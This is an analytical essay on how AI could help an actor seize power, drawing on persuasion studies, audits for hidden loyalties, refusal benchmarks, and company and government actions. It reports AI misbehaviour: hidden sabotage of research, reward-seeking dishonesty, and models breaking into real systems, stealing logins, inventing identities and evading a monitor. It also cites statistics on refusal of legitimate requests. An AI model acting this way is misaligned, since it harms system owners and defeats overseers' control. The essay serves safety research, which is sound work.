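Gunitsky claims only that AI will need engineers "for the foreseeable future", and mentions a prominent AI researcher who told him that systems would soon be fully autonomous. The evidence in late 2026 supports Gunitsky, since AI makes researchers much faster but still does poorly at running a research project alone. But the actors in Forethought's scenarios have AI that can do all the work of AI research. A system that can design its own successor can presumably also retrain a face-recognition program. The engineers would then lose their power at about the same time as the company stopped needing its human researchers.

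A ruler would depend on some people for longer. Chips wear out, power stations need repairs, and the factories that make the most advanced chips are in only a few places. A ruler without capable robots would still need technicians, and one without chip factories would need foreign suppliers, though a stockpile of chips might last for years. Technicians and suppliers could do serious harm by stopping work, but most of them could not secretly alter what the ruler sees.

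Once the engineers have gone, the AI is in the position that Gunitsky and Schneier describe. It decides which threats to report and how to present them, and the ruler cannot evaluate its work. If the AI is aligned with the ruler, the ruler has escaped the trade-off between loyalty and competence, but the people who could have discovered that it wasn't aligned have been dismissed.

King Murdas fits this case better than the one Gunitsky uses him to illustrate. No engineer betrays Murdas, because no people are left. The plot against him begins in the machinery he has made part of himself. So if AI can maintain itself, the objection becomes the familiar problem of alignment, which helps the rest of the country only if it worries the ruler enough to stop.

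### The same tools in the hands of opponents

*The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Steven Feldstein and Shreya Joshi, 2026) introduces ten essays for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on how both regimes and their opponents can use AI. Feldstein and Joshi argue that AI lets authoritarian leaders act faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Security forces can search messages, bank records, location data and drone footage much faster than human analysts could. As AI becomes cheaper to run, poorer and less capable governments can afford to do this too.

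Feldstein and Joshi's figures show digital repression increasing. On an index that covers surveillance, censorship, internet shutdowns and disinformation, the average score rose from 0.12 in 2021 to 0.16 in 2025. Scores rose in China, Russia and Myanmar, and also in countries that had scored low, such as the United States, Italy and Argentina. They have no doubt that AI is a big factor. The index alone cannot show this, because it also counts measures that don't require AI, such as internet shutdowns.

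On the other side, they describe three leaders who lost power. In Hungary, people exposed official corruption and opened channels outside the state-controlled media, which helped voters remove a powerful incumbent. In Nepal and Bangladesh, young protesters used smartphones and social media to organise against nepotism, and forced their leaders from office. In 2025, Davidson had named Hungary as perhaps the best recent example of a leader gradually removing checks and balances, but its voters have since shown that an executive coup can still fail after many years.

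These cases are better evidence about phones and social media than about AI. *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) reports that activists have begun to use AI agents, but so far governments have used AI on a much larger scale. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), describes how the authorities in Xinjiang, China, combine biometric data, phone tracking and automated risk scores to control the Uyghur population. Organising anonymously has generally become much harder for dissidents.

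All three successes also depended on opponents having much the same technology as the government, and on the government still needing officials, police officers and voters to cooperate. Forethought expects an actor seizing power to remove both conditions. Feldstein and Joshi show that today's AI does not reliably protect rulers. Their cases can't show what would happen if only one side had superintelligence, but they do support keeping comparable tools available to several actors.

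### Forethought's safeguards and what they would cost

Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for both AI companies and governments. Each of the three main ones addresses one risk factor most directly.

| Safeguard | Main risk factor | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use, which the AI itself follows | AI workforces loyal to one leader | Slower decisions, mistaken refusals, disputes over who interprets the rules |
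| Audits for secret loyalties | Secret loyalties | Delays, and access for outsiders to company secrets |
| Access shared among several institutions | Exclusive access to powerful abilities | More opportunities for misuse and theft |

Under the rules, companies would train their models to refuse to help with a coup, and governments would forbid the AI they use from serving a party's interests. The rules would also prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to seize power. Armed forces may dislike this, because they value quick obedience and people could die if an AI wrongly refused an order.

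Requiring AI to obey the law would also do little against a leader who changes the law first. Much of an executive coup proceeds this way, and a Carnegie Endowment essay (2025) warns that AI agents could give would-be autocrats more resources for such "autocratic legalism". An AI that followed every valid statute would help carry out the coup. To prevent this, its rules would have to require it to uphold some principles, such as regular elections, even if ordinary legislation overrode them. Someone would have to choose those principles, and elected governments might reasonably resent a company that did it for them.

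It is also hard to decide what the AI should do after it refuses. If it stands aside, a minority of disloyal machines can win, as in Davidson's example. If it fights back, it has to judge which side is legitimate, and a mistaken or misaligned AI might attack a lawful government. A middle course would be to have it report illegal orders to the courts and the legislature. This is less risky, but it works only while those bodies can still act on its reports.

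Auditors would look for a hidden loyalty in the model, its training data and the records of who changed what. Researchers have begun to practise on models with deliberately planted aims. Auditing a frontier model would take time that a company in a race is reluctant to give up, and the auditors would see secrets that rivals and foreign spies want. The auditors would also need to be independent of the company's leaders, who might have planted the loyalty themselves. Using the company's own AI to help would be risky, because it might be the disloyal system under investigation.

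For research and testing, companies make models that never refuse a request, like the one that Kastner's chief executive uses to plant loyalty to himself. A commenter on the report's summary suggested that such models might not need to exist, and the reply accepted this as plausible. Companies could probably train models that were useful internally but still had safeguards, make unrestricted versions only for particular tests, and delete them afterwards. Some tests would take longer to set up, but the burden looks small compared with that of an outside audit.

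Shared access would let other institutions keep up with the leader. A legislature, a supreme court or an independent regulator could use the same AI to examine the government's plans, and rival companies could use it to look for hidden loyalties in each other's products. However, each additional user might misuse the system or let someone steal it. Giving access to a few accountable institutions would be much safer than releasing the model to everyone, though someone would have to decide which institutions qualify.

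Access to the same model is also less useful without the compute to run it. A legislative committee that can afford a few hundred copies will not keep up with a company that runs millions. Parity would require public money for computers and for staff who know how to use them, in both the legislature and the executive.

The report also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one company's secret loyalty cannot spread to every system. This would raise costs and make it harder for systems to work together. It might also achieve less than it appears to, because dividing the contracts helps only if the other suppliers' systems would resist a seizure of power. If five companies each supplied an equal part of an automated army, each would control 20% of it, twice the share in Davidson's example.

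These safeguards are easier to introduce before AI has replaced the people who might demand them. Soldiers can insist on a lawful chain of command and engineers can insist on audits while armies and companies still need them.

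## Experiments on persuasion, hidden loyalties and obedience

Once AI has replaced the people who might refuse, the actor's success depends on whether the AI can win over voters, hide any secret loyalty from inspectors, and keep obeying the actor. Researchers have studied all three behaviors in existing models, which are far less capable than Prometheus or Agent-5.

### What one conversation can change

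The largest study of AI persuasion so far, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. Averaged across versions of the experiment, participants moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. For GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

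The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or what looked like facts. Instructing a model to give plenty of evidence worked better than instructing it to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. This is somewhat at odds with Kastner's expectation that Agent-5 would gain a great deal by learning what persuades each person. But the models in the study had only a short statement of the participant's views and a few details such as age and party, while Agent-5 would have years of private conversations.

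Extra training for persuasion helped more. It raised the effect of one small, freely available model from about six points to nine, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Others would therefore have persuasive AI too, though a leading company might keep the best training methods to itself.

Fact-checking showed that 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to use more facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a model with every feature set for maximum persuasion would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because one model told to make things up was no more persuasive than before. An actor could therefore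 mislead people mostly with true statements, as the Omegas do.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports four experiments on real votes: the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants exchanged three to five rounds of messages with a model. The American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. In it, about six minutes with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. This effect is much smaller than the one for policy issues, probably because most people already had firm opinions about Trump, but it is larger than political advertisements usually achieve. About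 a third of it lasted over a month.

Commenting on both studies in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) note that the models made more errors when arguing for right-wing positions. Instructions to stay truthful did not prevent this. A company could therefore mislead one side's voters more than the other's without anyone planning to.

The earlier studies in *Science* and *Nature* measured opinions and intentions, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour too, including whether people signed real petitions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that models were more persuasive than skilled human persuaders.

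### From one conversation to years of trusted news

The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics, and those in the election studies knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In Kastner's scenario, by contrast, the chief executive relies on a slight bias that nobody notices. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something close to this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

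Researchers built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

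The open conversation changed opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion changed them by 0.034. In an imaginary referendum, the open conversation would have moved 21% of the vote and the hidden persuasion about 1%, which is too little to distinguish from no change.

One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten users in the group never encountered the subject. The other reason is that passing remarks are not very persuasive. Velez and colleagues estimate that even users who did receive the message shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as others, but their views shifted no further.

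Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder would be easier to catch. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects, and the public noticed at once.

These results support the reader who doubted that Agent-5's slight favouritism could make a chief executive the real ruler of the country. They do not settle the matter, because Agent-5 also selects what people see on social media, where it does not have to wait for them to bring up politics. A small effect might also be enough to decide a close election, since the gap between two candidates changes by two points if one voter in a hundred changes sides.

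The Omegas' news channels differ from both kinds of experiment. People watch them by choice every day, so the message reaches them, and viewers seldom hear a good rebuttal because the Omegas own the opposing channels too. The channels also have about two years to earn trust first, whereas in the chatbot study, four weeks of ordinary use raised average trust only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

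Nobody has run a persuasion experiment that lasts for years, and the short ones are consistent with very different long-term effects. Suppose one conversation a month moves a person ten points, and 40% of that effect remains a month later. If the rest keeps fading at the same rate, the total never exceeds about 17 points, however many months the conversations continue. If the remaining 40% is permanent, the lasting effect grows by four points a month and reaches 48 points within a year. Both assumptions fit a single follow-up after one month. Velez and colleagues surveyed users every week and saw no clear sign that the effect was building up, but the dose was so small that this is weak evidence about a trusted news channel.

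### Can auditors find a planted aim?

Kastner assumes that checking an AI's aims is much harder than instilling them. Researchers have tested this by giving models hidden aims and asking other people to find them.

In 2025 Anthropic organised a blind game in which one group trained a model with a hidden aim and four teams investigated it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* reports that three of the four teams discovered the aim. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, the auditors succeeded only when they had access to the training data and to the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The fourth team could only ask the model questions, as is the case for most outside auditors.

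Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. The behaviours included secret loyalties, opposition to AI regulation and excessive flattery. An AI investigator examined each model many times, and an attempt counted as a success if any of its ten final guesses was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only converse with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Tools for examining the inside of the model helped less than tools for questioning it in more varied ways.

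Some hidden behaviours were much harder to find than others. By conversation alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. Repeating an audit that is bad at finding a particular aim therefore helps less than it would if every attempt had the same independent 35.5% chance of success, in which case three attempts would find the behaviour 73% of the time. A stronger investigator might do better, since this one used a fairly small model. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often such an audit would wrongly flag a model without one.

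A model's loyalty to one person may be especially hard to detect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that auditors who could not look inside the models did better if they knew whom a model served, but still missed most cases. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors also could not reliably tell which of five models were hiding how capable they were.

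One public case already looks a little like a loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, mentions a model in general use that regularly consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This does not prove that anyone intended the behavior, and it was visible enough for outsiders to notice.

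Kastner's assumption therefore seems fairly plausible when outsiders can only talk to a model, but doubtful when investigators have full access. A chief executive who had planted a loyalty would have a strong reason to refuse that access.

### How often do models refuse to help?

In March 2026, political scientist Andrew Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian rulers. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request for help, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half of these requests and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

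All five models did much worse when Hall asked them for routine work on software that plainly served an authoritarian purpose, such as fixing a fault in a database that scored citizens' behaviour, and complied almost every time. This may matter more for the scenarios than the direct requests do, because most of the work in a seizure of power is ordinary tasks. The purpose of the work was clear from Hall's requests, whereas the Omegas' employees cannot see what their work is for.

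*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models on 576 requests for help with gaining power or reducing someone else's. For comparison, it also included sensitive requests that would not shift power.

| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| To reduce another party's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
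| To take power from another party | 23.6% |
| – from an individual | 13.8% |
| – from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something sensitive that shifts no power | 20.3% |

The requests behind these rates range from rivalry at work to national government, and they never mention violence, fraud or any other method. Many have a lawful answer, and a model counted as refusing only if it gave no significant help. The rates therefore do not show that models would help with three coups out of four. But the models gave some help with well over half the requests in which a whole society would lose power to the user. The average refusal rate across all three kinds of power-shifting request varied from 1.0% for the most compliant model to 35.1% for the strictest, so a user whose request was refused could try another company's model.

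The models were also more likely to refuse requests that would shift power when the user claimed to be an AI agent, with the odds of a refusal roughly doubling. This might make it harder for an AI to recruit other companies' systems for a takeover, although the AI could pretend to be human.

Some companies' models are also more willing than others to spread propaganda. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes such as terrorism, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request.

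Stricter refusals could do harm after a seizure of power, when citizens may need help to resist. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked 18 versions of various models to help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, even though in most cases they discussed why the rule did not deserve obedience. Models that refuse such requests would be useful to a ruler who had seized power and now made the rules.

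These refusals might not stop the actor. Hall points out that tests of public models cannot show what the head of a company could do by changing the model. Refusals are a better defence against an ambitious minister or general who has to use the same product as everyone else.

### Could the actor rely on its own AI?

Removing a model's refusals does not make it loyal. Researchers at Anthropic found records of models that secretly sabotaged AI research because they objected to the experiment. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro let the work appear successful and revealed what it had done only when asked directly. An AI that disapproved of a coup might secretly sabotage it in the same way.

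Training may cause a different problem. Companies train models partly with graders, automated systems that score the models' work. A model may learn to do whatever earns a high score instead of what its developers want, and nobody can tell the difference while both lead to the same behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and comparing what the copies did.

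The experiments used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so its honesty depended far more on what it expected to be rewarded for.

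If the actor's AI has learned obedience in this way, it will look loyal for as long as the actor decides what earns a reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pleases its graders only to protect some other aim has no reason to continue once the graders lose power over it. Seizing power might end the actor's control over the AI, because the actor would then depend on it for almost everything.

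The experiment also qualifies Kastner's point that a loyal AI and a scheming one look the same from outside, since changing what a model believes may tell them apart. The late version of o3 would have passed a simple honesty test 91% of the time if it thought the grader wanted honesty. Only comparing its behavior under different beliefs about the grader exposed it. But to make such a comparison, an actor would have to let skilled researchers study the AI the plot depended on. The results may overstate the problem in finished products, which do receive safety training.

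Events outside the laboratory give more reason for doubt. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to run in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set them up wrongly. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to get into a security company's database.

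Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic largely believed it in July but had changed its mind by September. When its researchers replayed the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was beyond doubt. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it had pursued its task recklessly. Tests before the model's release had given no warning of anything so serious. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would also have missed the attack, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

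Anthropic found no sign in these four incidents that a model had aims of its own or tried to hide what it did. Mythos 5 was, in a sense, too eager to complete the exercise. An AI with this fault would still be dangerous to conspirators who depend on secrecy, because it might do something conspicuous to finish a minor task. They would also struggle to judge its motives. Anthropic's first public explanation was wrong even though the company had complete records and a large staff of specialists.

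A separate incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had intentionally given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the model took a series of unauthorised actions. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* (2026) adds that it invented identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code. Kastner's plot requires this sort of influence over particular people, which the large persuasion experiments do not measure, but an attempt is not evidence that such persuasion works reliably.

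In a simulated version of the first incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This progress is encouraging for an honest company, but 30% is still very high for someone who has to give an AI control of an army. However, an exercise that tells a model to attack a computer is hardly a typical situation.

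### Why superintelligence is beyond the reach of these tests

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much compute makes it about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, another ten points would take about two million times as much compute, so adding compute alone looks like a poor way to control public opinion. But the estimate comes from models of mid-2025 and earlier, which used kinds of argument that people already know. A superintelligence might discover new kinds, or it might reach a limit in human minds that no argument can overcome, as some theories of communication suggest. Experiments with weaker persuaders cannot show which would happen.

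The audits have a different limitation, which is that the researchers could calculate success rates only because they had planted the aims themselves. Nobody would have the answers to check against if a superintelligence's aims had emerged in training. The superintelligence might also recognise the audit. Højmark and colleagues found that current models sometimes recognise tests and then choose the response they think the testers want. A clean result becomes weaker evidence as AIs get better at this.

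Tests of obedience can't offer a model a real chance to take over a country. Anthropic had a smaller version of this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident. The newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the company is cautious about what the results imply for real systems. An actor could find out how a superintelligence would behave with real power over a country only by giving it that power.

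## What companies and governments have done

No actor is known to have used AI to seize power over a country, so the public record cannot confirm any of the scenarios as a whole, but it does include counterparts to several parts of them. The evidence is much stronger for what people did than for why they did it. Emails, orders and court rulings settle many questions of fact, while most claims about motive come from opponents of the people involved.

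### OpenAI's founders and the "AGI dictatorship"

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested to Elon Musk that they start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought nobody could stop AI and somebody other than Google should build it first. A month later he proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk, Altman, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide what that required when it was not obvious. "Agree on all", Musk replied. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails made public by OpenAI and through the two men's later lawsuit. The five-person group would be smaller than the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, and voters would have chosen none of its members.

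In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI company, was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he wrote that he and the other founders had created OpenAI to ensure that no single company or person controlled AI. But they did not intend to share all their research for ever. That January Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, had told the others that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the result, but that OpenAI did not have to share the science. Musk replied, "Yup". Tegmark's Omegas have much the same attitude to secrecy and the public good.

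By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computers, and they began negotiating over a company that could raise it. OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails from these talks. Under the terms Musk set out on 13 September 2017, he would appoint four directors, and three more seats would go to Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. With sixteen, he would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level.

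Under the voting rules, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. Any two of Musk's four appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven, where he had a majority, so the loss of control he promised would have depended on his own consent. Nothing in the email suggests that he planned this, and he mentioned that he was very tired when he wrote it.

Sutskever and Brockman replied on 20 September in an email to Musk and Altman. They wrote that Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but had shown during the talks that absolute control was extremely important to him. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they told Musk it would be a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". Musk had apparently told them that they could always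 leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter far more than any individual who left.

They were almost as critical of Altman, asking why the title of chief executive was so important to him and how AGI was connected to his political goals. They admitted that the prospect of getting rich had kept them from raising the question of control earlier.

Musk said he would stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to remaining a nonprofit. He resigned as co-chair in February 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

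The emails prove that Musk asked for initial control and that two of his partners feared he would keep it, but not that he wanted to rule anything. OpenAI chose which emails to publish while it was fighting him in court. Musk's lawyers have relied on Brockman's private diary for November 2017 to argue that Musk's co-founders "secretly had other plans". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* quotes that passage to dispute it.

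### How the lawsuit ended, and what it revealed about the board

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep OpenAI a charity. According to Michigan Public (2026), he wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He also wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The judge adopted their verdict and dismissed his claims, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. The jury answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), so it did not consider whether anyone had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal to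 the Ninth Circuit.

Altman testified that he and his co-founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. The trial also covered November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. Witnesses, including two former directors, described concerns about his truthfulness. The Omegas have no way to remove their chief executive, whereas OpenAI's board had that power but gave in after nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Employees' ability to quit usually restrains a leader, but in this case it protected him. In *AI 2027*, staff protests save OpenBrain's chief executive in the same way.

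### Models that the public cannot use

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Anthropic limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the members of Project Glasswing, which include Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Members use Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers have a similar model. Anthropic reasoned that the repairs might take years, while AI would advance a lot within months.

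These are sound reasons, and the project should make it harder for anyone to seize power by hacking. It also let one company choose who could defend themselves. No law required Anthropic to include a particular hospital, parliament or foreign government, or to explain why it left one out. Forethought warns about exclusive access to powerful AI, which restrictions like this one create even when the motive is caution. But Anthropic announced the model and shared it with Google, one of its main rivals, while Kastner's chief executive tells nobody what his AI can do.

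The companies have also been fairly open about their most important internal use of AI. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research computing power used by AI to write code for its staff had risen a hundredfold in six months. Piper thinks the public does not know about these plans and would try to stop them if it did. If she is right, an actor may need less secrecy than Tegmark imagined, because few people read what the companies publish.

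Publication has limits too. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, takes this as an admission that a long report is not necessarily complete. To address this, Amodei proposed letting outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees, which Anthropic has since begun to do.

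### Anthropic's self-imposed delays

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced further steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic has postponed the start of the main training run for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment work. It has paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

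The 14-day wait is the most relevant to a secret seizure of power. In Kastner's scenario, Agent-4 passes on its hidden loyalty by designing Agent-5. A wait before each new model starts such work gives people time to check it for a hidden loyalty while the previous generation is still doing the research. The check would help little if only the chief executive's own staff did it, so the outside evaluators matter more than the number of days. The experiments on planted aims suggest that these evaluators would need access to the training data and the model's weights.

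The halt to general releases, however, widens the gap in access between Anthropic and the public. While it lasts, Anthropic's researchers can use a new model after two weeks, but the public has to wait indefinitely. The Centre for Future Generations described a similar effect in its "Diplomacy" scenario, where a ban on new releases leaves the companies with much better AI than anyone else.

Amodei also proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace for the most capable AI. None of these headings mentions a company's leaders seizing power, although the evaluators might detect an attempt.

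Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

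Amodei rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build such AI first. The Omegas reason the same way, as OpenAI's founders did about Google. Someone could make this argument sincerely or as an excuse, so it is little evidence of motive. The six-week delay is better evidence because it gives rivals time to catch up, which an actor racing for a secret lead would be reluctant to allow. Unless the evaluators confirm the delay, outsiders have to trust that it is real.

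### Washington learns to withdraw a model

Most of the scenarios in which a company seizes power depend on the government finding out too late. In 2026 the American government began examining models before their release and intervening.

An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June an export-control order made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

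This is a stronger check on companies than anything in Kastner's story, where the government creates its committee after the secret loyalty is in place. But it depends on a company submitting its best model. Officials who test the version meant for customers learn nothing about one the company keeps for internal use, and 30 days may be too short to find a well-hidden loyalty in the version they receive.

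The arrangement also gives power to whoever runs the executive branch. For up to 30 days, the company and the president's agencies have access to a model that Congress, the courts and the opposition do not. A president who can have a product withdrawn can also pressure a company that refuses a request. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. There is no public evidence that officials have used their early access to gain power at home, but so little has been published that this is only weak evidence that they haven't.

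### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar limits.

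In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the government's designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for what the company had said. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

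Each side's argument corresponds to a danger in Forethought's report. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, and the appeals court majority accepted this. A company that could change how an army's AI behaves would be in Dr Reeves's position. Anthropic was trying to keep its models out of work that a head of government could turn against the country's own citizens.

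The record shows that a supplier's refusal is a weaker check than it looks if the government can punish the supplier and buy from a competitor. It does not establish that the administration wants AI for surveillance at home or that Anthropic wants a veto over the armed forces, though people who distrust either one may conclude so. A defence ministry has ordinary reasons to dislike a contractor's conditions, and a company has ordinary reasons to avoid a scandal.

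### A constitution without a court

On 29 September 2026, about 20 executives and investors had lunch with President Trump at the White House. They included Musk, Amodei, Brockman, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Sundar Pichai of Google. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary and "morally binding" commitments that Trump compared to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

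Under the accord, companies should monitor their models during training, assign a team to prevent unintended break-ins to other systems, and hire independent auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The reports go to an independent committee, which Zuckerberg said would be each company's own board. The Speaker of the House mentioned consequences for companies that break the agreement but did not specify them.

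The main weakness of these audits as a safeguard against a human takeover is who receives the findings. An auditor who found that a chief executive had given the company's AI a secret loyalty would report it to a board that the chief executive might control. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes. Even an independent board may lack the power to act effectively. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

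Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Görgen notes that the board has no defined members, timetable or powers. So far nothing suggests that it would control what an AI does, as the outwardly similar Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* does.

Recent incidents give some idea of how well the companies report on themselves. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a published list of incidents. Görgen writes that the companies concealed their incidents. OpenAI did report late, but poor organisation would explain the delay as well as deliberate concealment would.

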